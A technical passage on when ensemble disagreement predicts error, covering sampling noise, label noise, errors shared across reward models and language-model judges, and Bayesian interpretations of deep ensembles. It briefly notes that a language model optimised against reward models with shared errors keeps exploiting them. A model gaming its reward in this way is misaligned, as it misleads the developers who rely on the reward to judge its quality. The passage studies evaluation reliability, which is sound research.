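The ceilings so far assume that s is known exactly, which would take an unlimited number of members. With M members, the sample variance is only an estimate of s². If the members are normally distributed, its standard deviation, relative to the true variance, is

√(2 / (M − 1)).

If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of their sample variance, as a fraction of the true variance, is 1.0 for three members, 0.71 for five and still 0.22 for 42. When the true variance is 1, five members will give an estimate below 0.27 about one time in ten, and above 1.94 equally often. Two cases on which the ensemble is equally uncertain can therefore appear to differ by a factor of seven.

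The noise flattens the relationship between disagreement and error. Cases with a high sample variance include many whose members happened to land far apart, and the errors on those cases are smaller than the variance suggests. Cases with a low sample variance include many whose members happened to land close together, and their errors are larger than it suggests. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the size of the effect. If the squared error is plotted against the sample variance, an unlimited ideal ensemble has a slope of 1. For a finite one, after a small correction for the noise in the ensemble mean, the expected slope is

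Var(s²) / (Var(s²) + average sampling variance of the estimate).

The correlation between sample variance and squared error is multiplied by the square root of this slope, which lowers it. The results below are for normal members and b = 0.5.

| Members | Relative noise in the variance | Expected slope | Correlation of variance with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
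| 10 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 42 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |

With b = 0.3, the correlation between disagreement and error would be only 0.22 in an ideal five-member ensemble. Five is the default size for deep ensembles. Using so few members modestly reduces the accuracy of the mean but degrades the disagreement signal much more, because a variance is harder to estimate than a mean.

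Spaeth and Roberts also show how to estimate the expected slope from the members' outputs alone. They tested this on temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. First they treated one member as the truth and measured how well the spread of the others predicted its distance from their mean. The slopes fell well short of 1 in many places, and the formula reproduced their geographical pattern with a correlation above 0.99. They then used the real weather as the truth. Over about 85% of the globe, the slopes did not differ significantly from those expected of an ideal ensemble with so few members. Without the correction, someone could have blamed the forecasting model for low slopes that came from the small number of runs. The noise from having so few runs also makes real defects harder to detect.

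### Noise in the labels

Errors are usually measured against observations, which are themselves noisy. Grimit and Mass checked their forecasts against a smoothed reconstruction of the weather, and initial checks against direct observations suggested a weaker relationship between spread and error.

Label noise lowers the correlation between a regressor's ensemble variance and its squared error without making the ensemble any worse. For an ideal ensemble of unlimited size with b = 0.5, the correlation is 0.49 without noise. It drops to 0.36 when every label contains normal noise whose variance equals the average squared model error, and to 0.18 when the noise variance is four times as large. With five members, the correlations at these two noise levels are 0.27 and 0.13.

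Yes-or-no labels cause a worse problem. If q is again the true probability that a person prefers response A, the expected squared distance between p̄ and one person's choice is

E[(Y − p̄)²] = (q − p̄)² + q(1 − q).

In the earlier example with three groups of comparisons, p̄ was 0.7 throughout and q was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The expected squared errors are

- group one: 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13;
- group two: 0 + 0.21 = 0.21;
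- group three: 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

Group two has a higher squared error than group one, even though its average prediction is exactly right and group one's is off by 0.2. Groups one and three together have an average squared error of 0.21, the same as group two. Squared error therefore has zero correlation with disagreement for both ensembles in that example, although disagreement ranked the model errors perfectly in one ensemble and backwards in the other.

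Rearranging the formula shows that this isn't an accident of the example:

E[(Y − p̄)²] = p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − 2p̄)(q − p̄).

For a given prediction, the expected squared error changes linearly with the signed model error, q − p̄. If the prediction is above 50%, a model error of +0.2 lowers the expected squared error by as much as an error of −0.2 raises it. If the prediction is 50%, the label is always 0.5 away, so the squared error is 0.25 whether the true probability is 50% or 99%.

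If overestimates and underestimates cancel out among cases with the same prediction and the same disagreement, no number of labeled cases is enough to detect a relationship between disagreement and the size of the model error.

Measuring error against labels can also make disagreement seem to predict model error when it doesn't. Suppose the members' score gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every pair. After the sigmoid, the standard deviation of their probabilities is about 0.12 where the average is 50% but only 0.02 where it is 95%. If both average predictions are exactly right, the expected squared errors against labels are 0.25 and 0.05. Disagreement and squared error are then correlated because both are larger near 50%, even though there is no model error to predict.

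Human preference data are especially prone to these problems. Each comparison often has a single label, and many pairs consist of two responses of similar quality. For those pairs, q is close to 0.5 and the label noise is near its maximum of 0.25. A model error of 0.1, which matters when a system is choosing between responses, adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error. Collecting more labels per pair reduces the noise, but slowly. When q is near 0.5, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes labels from 25 people.

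### What to compare a reported correlation with

A fair comparison uses the correlation that an ideal ensemble would achieve with the same number of members, the same variation in spread and the same kind of labels. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, propose reporting the result as a score:

(r_observed − r_reference) / (r_perfect − r_reference).

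r_perfect is calculated by treating one randomly chosen member as the truth. The reference correlation can be zero, the value for a constant error estimate, or the correlation of some simple rule.

They applied the method to European rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin at four lead times. The observed correlation was 0.33 at one lead time, where the ideal value was 0.68, and 0.36 at another, where the ideal value was 0.49. The observed correlations are nearly the same, but with a reference of zero the first is 49% of the ideal value and the second is 73%. They also built a rule that predicted the size of the error from the amount of rain forecast, without using the spread, and it outperformed the ensemble on this score. Part of a positive correlation may therefore come from information already in the average prediction.

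Rasmussen and colleagues' simulated rank correlations serve the same purpose. On a set of metal compounds, a network trained to output its own uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.41, and a method based on distance from the training data had 0.22. The simulated values, which are the correlations implied by each method's stated uncertainties, were 0.56 and 0.27, with standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.06. Only the network fell clearly short of its simulated value, and it greatly overstated its largest uncertainties. It still ranked the errors better than the distance-based method, so the comparison with the simulated ceiling should accompany the raw correlation.

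These ceilings are calculated from the ensemble's own spread, so they can be wrong when the spread is wrong. In another of Rasmussen and colleagues' experiments, the observed rank correlation was 0.23, above the ceiling of 0.13, because the stated uncertainties varied too little. A more flexible rescaling widened their range without changing their order, which raised the ceiling to 0.24. An ensemble with the same disagreement everywhere has a ceiling of zero and can't fall short of it, even if its errors are much larger on some cases than on others. Hopson's later paper, *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), found a related trade-off in river-flow and temperature forecasts. Statistical correction could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it lost some of the information that varying spread could have provided.

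For a reward model tested on human choices, the simulation must also draw a yes-or-no label from the true probability supplied by the chosen member, then measure the error against that label. If the true probabilities are known, the simulation should omit this step, and label noise can't explain a low correlation. An ideal five-member ensemble with b = 0.5 reaches a correlation of only 0.37 between variance and squared error, so the correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 found in reward-model experiments don't count against an ensemble just because they are far from 1. They do count against it if the matching simulation gives a clearly higher value.

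## Errors that all members share

Even an ensemble with unlimited members and noise-free labels can be wrong without disagreeing, because all its members may make the same error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relationship between disagreement and error. For one input with true value f, member outputs V₁, …, V_M and average V̄,

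(V̄ − f)² = average of (V_j − f)² − average of (V_j − V̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. If V_j is member j's prediction, V̄ is the average prediction and f is the target, this follows from writing V_j − f as (V_j − V̄) + (V̄ − f), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their own average sum to zero. The identity holds for every case, however the members were trained.

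The four members from the background section predict 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 12.0. Their average is 10.5, and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.77 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 10, the members' mean squared error is 1.02 and the average's squared error is 0.25. If the true value is 13, these errors rise to 7.02 and 6.25.

Because of the minus sign, more disagreement means a smaller ensemble error if the members' mean squared error stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby write, "We want the networks to disagree!" Disagreement can therefore signal error only if the members' mean squared error rises from one case to the next by more than the disagreement does.

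This explains the difference between ensembles A and B, which had the same reliability diagram. In ensemble B, the members' mean squared error is 0.04 in all three groups, so the average has to be more accurate where the members disagree. In ensemble A, the members' mean squared error is 0.08 in the two groups where they disagree and zero in the third, so error rises with disagreement.

Since a squared error cannot be negative, disagreement is also a lower bound on the members' mean squared error. High disagreement therefore means that their mean squared error is high, although their errors may cancel and leave the ensemble's answer correct. When disagreement is low, both the members' errors and the ensemble's error may be small or large.

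### Splitting the error in two

Write each member's error as

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the shared error and u_j is the member-specific error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this model for ensembles of reward models and AI judges. Assume that c and all the u_j average zero over cases and are independent of each other. The error of the average prediction is c plus the mean of the u_j, so

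Var(error of the average) = Var(c) + Var(u) / M.

Disagreement depends on each member's distance from the average. Since c is in every member's output, it drops out of that distance, and only the spread of the u_j remains. The variance of M independent draws around their own mean is, in expectation, (M − 1)/M times the true variance. Hence

expected disagreement = ((M − 1) / M) × Var(u).

As the number of members (M) grows, averaging removes more of the error that members don't share (u), and the ensemble's error approaches the part they do share (c). Disagreement among the members still measures only u.

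The correlation between two members' errors is ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). The table shows the effect of ρ for five members whose errors each have a variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members | Effective number with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2 |
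| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In each row, the error variance and the disagreement sum to 1, as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity requires. Someone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore rank these four ensembles in the reverse of their true order.

The effective number of members is

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

An ensemble's effective size is the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. When the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.8, five members have an effective size of 1.19, and adding more members cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or 1.25.

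Members share some error even in the ideal ensemble of the previous section, where the truth behaves like one more draw from the members' distribution. The truth's distance from the centre of that distribution enters every member's error, and it has the same variance as each member's own distance from the centre, so half of the error variance is shared and ρ = 0.5. A higher correlation means that the members disagree too little for the size of their error. When ρ = 0.8, Var(c) is four times Var(u), so a large ensemble's typical error is twice the standard deviation of its members.

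### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

It would be useful to estimate c from the members' outputs, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further information. Leaving aside constant offsets, each member's score for a response is its true quality plus an error, q + e_j. Take any function h of the responses that averages zero. Now suppose that the true quality is really q + h and each member's error is really e_j − h. Then

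(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j.

The scores are unchanged, and so is every statistic computed from them, including the disagreement. But the error of the average has changed by h on each response.

Suppose every member scores a long answer at +1 and a short answer at −1. The long answer may be better by 2 points, or the two answers may be equally good and every member may add a point for length and subtract one for brevity. The scores are the same in both cases, so adding more members with the same bias wouldn't help distinguish the two cases.

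The proof allows h to be any function with a mean of zero, which in effect assumes that nothing is known about true quality apart from the scores. This is often too pessimistic. Checking a mathematical answer, or knowing that two responses are paraphrases of equal quality, rules out many choices of h. A separate measurement of quality also helps, although Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the measurement looks like shared error.

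Logical contradictions can also reveal shared errors without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of language models to judge claims and their complements, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other 4, at least one model does not accept the true claim, so the shared error is not certified. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like two correct answers. Swapping which claim is true would turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any output, which is the yes-or-no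 version of Afrin and Shihab's result.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models this way. On three of their datasets, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. Contradictions alone were enough to certify only 2% to 11% as false. The check works worst on models trained to answer complementary claims consistently, because their shared errors rarely produce contradictions.

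Other methods estimate error rates from agreement without labels or logic, but must rely on an assumption instead. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that the members' errors are independent given the correct answer, which rules out shared error. When Gorbett and colleagues used this method to set an upper limit on shared error in judgements of film reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for most pairs of models.

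### How shared errors can leave the average calibrated

A calibration test uses labels, so it does rule out some shared errors, but not those that cancel among cases with the same prediction.

Suppose every member overrates confident-sounding summaries by 0.1 and underrates cautious ones by 0.1. If the pairs that the ensemble gives 70% are split evenly between the two kinds, half have a true probability of 60% and half have 80%. The outcome occurs in 70% of these pairs, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. Its members also agree completely, yet its prediction is off by 0.1 on every pair. This is the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured in single networks, and averaging cannot reduce it if every member has the same loss on the same cases.

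Ordinary training can produce a well-calibrated ensemble whose disagreement only weakly predicts its errors. Suppose the members are small output heads on one frozen language model, and that model discards a detail they need, such as whether a number in a summary matches the source. Each head can then do no better than predict the average true probability across all source-summary pairs that look the same without that detail. These predictions are calibrated by construction. With more training data, every head approaches them, so calibration improves and the errors specific to each head shrink towards zero, along with the disagreement between heads. The error they share remains, because they still can't detect wrong numbers.

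Recalibration doesn't help much with shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 language models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and measured errors in powers of ten. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A linear correction, fitted on questions with known answers and applied to others, removed the models' overall bias, but it changed the variance of the errors that a model repeated on individual questions by a median of only 0.5%.

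### Where shared errors come from

Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward-model ensembles were more useful when their members came from different pretraining runs, though all the members still shared some errors.

The comparisons used for fine-tuning are another source of shared errors. If they include no summaries of court rulings, no member learns to judge such summaries. Training each member on a different random half of the comparisons makes the members differ, but no half can contain a kind of example that the full dataset lacks.

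Biases among the human raters are harder to detect. If raters favour long answers whatever their quality, every member learns to favour them too. The members can still predict those raters' choices perfectly, so the bias doesn't appear as error when developers test the ensemble on more choices by the same raters. It appears only when someone measures quality in another way.

The result for optimisation follows from the formula for Var(error of the average). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models with unbiased errors grows, a language model optimised against it approaches the performance it would have with the true reward. If the reward models share errors, the language model continues to exploit them.

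### Measurements across language models

Using models from different companies does not fully avoid the problem, even though they have different pretraining runs and partly different data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

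Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy mattered more. On the first set, a shared company raised this rate by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Better models make fewer errors, but they share a larger fraction of them with other good models.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Whether the models or the questions cause the agreement makes no difference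 to someone relying on disagreement, because the members agree on the wrong answer either way.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Five of them would be worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

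Lowering the correlation between members' errors can leave the number of errors they share almost unchanged, because that number also depends on how often each member is wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, small classifiers read each model's internal activations to decide whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

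Errors are most correlated when a single model answers the same question repeatedly. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two such answers had a correlation of 0.91, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

Disagreement can change a great deal while error barely changes. In one experiment, five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own. The typical spread fell by 93%, but the variance of the shared error fell by only 0.9%. In a second experiment, copies that revised without seeing the others' answers nearly doubled their spread, from 0.22 to 0.43 powers of ten. Their error still fell slightly, about as much as it did for copies that saw the others' answers.

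These groups all differ from the usual reward-model ensemble. Repeated answers from one model come from the same weights, so they have more in common than answers from separately trained members. Models from different companies probably have less in common than members fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The measured correlations also reflect any mistakes in the answer key, which count against every model at once. An audit suggested that this effect was small in Fortuna and Bertalanič's case, because only 5.5% of the questions had a suspicious answer.

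### When disagreement still ranks errors

Disagreement can be useful even when members' errors are highly correlated. Suppose the variance of the shared error, Var(c), is four times the variance of the member-specific error, Var(u), on every case, easy or hard. Cases with more disagreement then have larger expected errors, so disagreement ranks cases perfectly by expected error. It underestimates the size of those errors, but one constant fitted to labelled data can correct that. How well disagreement ranks cases depends on whether shared and member-specific error grow on the same cases.

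A lack of training data can increase both the members' disagreement and their shared error. Far from any training example, members extrapolate differently, and their average is also likely to be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 random points from a square wave and found that disagreement followed error closely, though not perfectly. By contrast, a bias among labellers or a detail that no member uses can increase the shared error on familiar inputs, where the members have plenty of data and agree.

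*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles of image classifiers, comparing the variance of the members' probabilities with the squared error of their average for each image. For correctly classified images, the two rose together almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, at least in large networks, which seems to strongly support the view that disagreement predicts error. For misclassified images, the squared error was larger than the variance.

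Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the variance of a set of probabilities with mean p̄ can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄). If an ensemble's members give the right class an average probability of 99%, the ensemble's squared error for that class is 0.0001 and the variance is at most 0.0099. If they give it an average of 1%, the variance has the same limit, but the squared error is 0.98. The members of a confidently wrong ensemble therefore can't disagree much. Chen and colleagues also measured error against labels instead of true probabilities, so their result includes label noise and doesn't establish that disagreement tracks model error.

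Kohli's panel shows how well disagreement can still rank items by risk of error when members share errors. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, and on about 63% of the rest. A unanimous vote also makes the average prediction extreme, so the average alone would have separated these two groups equally well. A rule that sends only disputed cases to a person would have missed the 29 of the panel's 280 errors that were on unanimous items.

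## Whether different training seeds sample what is unknown

Treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty assumes that the members behave like random draws from the functions that are still plausible given the training data. Bayesian statistics defines this plausibility precisely. A prior distribution gives each function a weight before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule reweights the functions by how well they fit the data, which produces the posterior distribution. If the posterior splits its weight equally between a function that predicts 10% for some comparison and one that predicts 90%, about half the members should predict each. When the prior is right, the truth behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so an ensemble of posterior draws is the ideal ensemble described earlier.

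A training seed, however, only sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that different seeds will produce functions in proportion to how plausible those functions are. Young proves two theorems about cases where they don't. In one, disagreement disappears while the uncertainty remains. In the other, the amount of disagreement depends on how large the random starting weights are.

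### How training can remove disagreement but not uncertainty

In Young's two-region example from the background section, every training label is a coin flip at input 0, and a hidden bit decides the label at input 1. The experiment uses a noisy version in which the label at input 1 matches the bit 90% of the time. Each member trains on a long stream of such problems, each with a new hidden bit, new coin flips from input 0, and one label from input 1 that the member must predict.

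The coin flips carry no information about the bit, so a member can't tell whether the label is likely to be 0 or 1. Over the whole stream, the label is 1 half the time. A member that always predicts a probability p for label 1 therefore has an expected log loss of

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

For an outcome with a 50% chance of happening, the expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.693. Always predicting 90% would give a loss of 1.204. Every well-trained member therefore learns to predict 50%, whatever its seed, so the members don't disagree.

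Someone who knew the bit would predict 90% or 10% and have an expected loss of 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for someone who predicted 50%. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble that sampled the posterior would have half its members at 90% and half at 10%, like the contradictory pair in the background section, whose mutual information was also 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). Training instead produces the undecided pair, with every member at 50%, so the ensemble's disagreement is zero and shows none of this uncertainty.

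Young proves that disagreement between members tends to zero under three conditions. The best prediction must be unique, and the networks must be able to represent it. Training must bring the network from every seed close to that prediction. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, vary continuously with the predictions and equal zero when the members agree. The result holds for any number of members, so a larger ensemble doesn't prevent the collapse.

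In the experiment, ensembles of eight small networks read 12 coin flips and predicted the label at input 1. After 10 training steps, their mutual information averaged 0.231 nats over ten repeats. This was fairly close to the true value of 0.368 only because the networks still reflected their random starting weights. After 30,000 steps, the mutual information was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value.

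The result still holds if a few training examples come from input 1. In the 90% version, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains if training sets average fewer than about 0.78 examples from input 1. More data from the usual source can even increase the uncertainty. In another of Young's constructions, two hypotheses agree about every input in the training range but differ outside it. As the number of training examples rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, because the extra data made the two hypotheses' predictions there differ more. Developers often check that an uncertainty estimate shrinks as the dataset grows, but a correct estimate would fail that check here.

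### Why the hedge passes calibration checks

Across the stream of problems, the label at input 1 equals 1 in half the cases, so a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated. It stays calibrated when the problems are sorted by their coin flips, because half the labels in every group are still 1. A test for grouping loss would also find none, since it can detect only differences that are predictable from the inputs, and these inputs contain no information about the bit. Young concludes that recalibration can't remove this kind of uncertainty. The average prediction already equals the true probability given everything the model can observe. An ensemble of posterior draws would pass these tests too, because its average is also 50% on every problem.

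A real deployment has only one hidden bit, so 90% of the labels collected at input 1 would be the same, and a handful of them would show that the 50% prediction is wrong. But a validation set usually comes from the same source as the training data. In this example it would contain only coin flips from input 0, for which 50% is correct.

### When disagreement is left over from the starting weights

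Young's second theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. The prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the labels have no noise, and each member's weights start as independent normal draws with standard deviation a. Many combinations of weights fit the data exactly, and the one a member reaches depends on its starting weights.

Suppose each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, trained on one example with input (1, 0) and label 3. Training sets the first weight to 3. The second weight never affects the training error, so it keeps its random starting value, which has standard deviation a across members. For the input (1, 2), a member predicts 3 plus twice its second weight, so the variance across members is 4a². This variance is 0.04 when a = 0.1 and 4 when a = 1, although the training data are the same.

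In general, training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. If x⊥ is the component of the query at right angles to all of them, then

disagreement = a² × |x⊥|².

If a Bayesian prior gives each true weight a standard deviation of τ, the posterior variance is τ² × |x⊥|². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (a/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members. For values of a from 0.03 to 10, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the Bayesian value only when a = τ.

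This is less damaging than the first theorem. Both variances are proportional to |x⊥|², so the ensemble variance ranks queries in the same order as the Bayesian variance, whatever the value of a. That ranking is enough to choose which cases to label or defer, but an uncertainty penalty would first need to be rescaled using labelled cases away from the training data.

The ranking fails if the prior differs between weights. Suppose there are three weights, the only training input is (1, 0, 0), and the prior standard deviations of the second and third weights are 10 and 0.1. Because the members' starting weights are all drawn from one common distribution, the members disagree equally about the queries (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), but the posterior variances are 100 and 0.01.

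### What the theorems imply for an ordinary deep ensemble

The first theorem is about predictors trained across many datasets until they reach the best possible prediction, but an ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset. If that dataset has no examples at input 1, the loss does not directly train the members to predict 50% there, and they may well disagree. Within the training data, members can still all learn the same average, as the output heads in the previous section did when they averaged over a detail they couldn't see.

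The collapse is incomplete in practice, even for prior-data fitted networks, which train on many synthetic datasets and then predict for a new dataset in a single pass. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with a reference computed by extensive sampling from the posterior. The networks came very close to the Bayesian prediction, with small gaps mainly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. However, independently trained networks still disagreed, even when the models were larger.

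That remaining disagreement does not measure the missing epistemic uncertainty. Hülskamp and colleagues separate two kinds of error. Even the exact Bayesian prediction makes errors, because a finite dataset leaves the task uncertain, and the network makes further errors in approximating that prediction. Under the training distribution, disagreement reflects only the part of the approximation error that differs between networks. In the two-region example, it would measure how far the members are from 50%, not how much the hidden bit matters.

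The second theorem's setting is closer to that of an ordinary ensemble, since a large network can usually fit its training set in many ways. But deep networks are nonlinear and learn their own features. Common training settings also change the result. In the example with two weights, a small penalty on the squared weights would pull the second weight to zero in every member, removing the disagreement. Young suggests, though neither theorem proves, that practical ensembles, with limited training, tuned starting weights and early stopping, fall between the cases the two theorems cover.

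*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supports the same conclusion for models closer to real networks. It studies regressors that compute many random features of the input and train only the weights on them, and it proves that an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance across members is therefore the expected squared change in a member's prediction if that member were made infinitely wide, which measures sensitivity to model size.

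If the features are normally distributed, this variance is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. The constant of proportionality scales as 1 / (D − N − 1) for N examples and D features, so with six examples, going from 200 to 2,000 features cuts the variance about tenfold without any new data. With the more realistic ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances had substantially different patterns across inputs, so rescaling by a constant could not correct the disagreement.

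Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, also found that disagreement collapsed as neural networks grew larger, in models ranging from simple networks to modern vision models. He suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones inside it. If each ensemble member is the average of ten independent models, the variance between members is a tenth of the variance between those models. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into diverse sub-models.

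For extremely wide networks trained with squared error, the ensemble's variance has an exact formula, which He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) list alongside those for several other methods in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The formula contains the training inputs but not the labels. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the same wide-network limit, this variance equals, up to a constant factor, the expected squared error of a network trained without labels to imitate a fixed random network on the same inputs. Disagreement of this kind can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not a familiar region where the true function is unusually hard to learn. Making the ensemble properly Bayesian would not remove this limitation, because a Gaussian process with fixed settings has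 it too.

### Adding a prior to each member

If the starting weights don't represent a sensible prior, one remedy is to add a prior deliberately. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a linear model whose prior and label noise are both normal. For each member, they draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior and add fresh random noise to every label. They then choose the weights θ that minimise

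sum of squared errors on the noisy labels + (σ²/λ) × |θ − θ̃|²,

where σ² is the noise variance and λ is the prior variance of each weight. The solution is an exact draw from the posterior. Where the data say nothing, each member stays at its own prior draw, so the members disagree by the right amount. In the example with two weights, the second weight would have a variance of λ across members.

For deep networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a different form, in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network that serves as a prior. Training fits the sum to the data, so the members agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. Without the fixed networks, the ensemble of an agent that has never received a reward may predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. The fixed networks make the members disagree about those places,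 which gives the agent a reason to explore them. Osband and colleagues found that this method worked much better than ensembles without a prior, although for nonlinear networks the members are no longer exact posterior draws. The penalty in *RewardUQ* that keeps each output head near its own random starting point follows the same idea.

The correction by He and colleagues is exact for infinitely wide networks. Two kernels (functions of pairs of inputs) describe such a network. One gives the covariance of its random outputs before training, and the other, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one input changes the output at another. A trained network is a posterior draw only if the two kernels are equal up to a constant, which they aren't in a standard network. Training changes every layer, but the starting function lacks the share of the variance that corresponds to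 the earlier layers. He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member. The average prediction of an infinite ensemble stays the same, and the variance never falls below the standard ensemble's.

The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the test data were:

- On flight delays, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test flights resembled the training flights, and better on flights from later in the year.
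- After training on handwritten digits, they made about 0.2% more errors on new digits. On a test set that also included unfamiliar images, their error among predictions with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower than that of the other methods.
- On a harder pair of image datasets, their confidence separated right from wrong answers no more clearly than that of standard ensembles.

Someone still has to choose the prior's scale in these methods. For the image classifiers, He and colleagues found that this choice could involve a tradeoff between accuracy on familiar inputs and performance on unfamiliar ones. Random prior functions also would not prevent the collapse in Young's first experiment, because the training loss there included the label at input 1. Each trainable network would learn to cancel the fixed network added to it, and their sum would return to 50%.

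Another approach trains the members together and penalises similarity between them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes such repulsive ensembles as a way to stop members from collapsing to similar functions, and lists uses in particle physics and cosmology. Processing a standard ensemble's outputs after training is a weaker remedy. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that a method that converts the members' predictions into sets of possible probabilities still depends on the variation that random starting weights produced.

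### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian anyway

Some researchers argue that standard ensembles need no such correction. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data. The proof assumes that every member fits the training data as well as any network can. A prior restricted to such networks maximises the probability of the data. Since these networks all fit equally well, the posterior given by Bayes' rule equals the prior.

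The theorem barely restricts how much an ensemble's members disagree. Any distribution over the best-fitting networks qualifies, including one that puts all its weight on a single network. With training data only at input 0, an ensemble whose members all predict 50% at input 1 is as valid as one whose members are split between 10% and 90%. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no way to choose between such priors, and that a prior equal to its posterior could be said to trivialise Bayesian inference.

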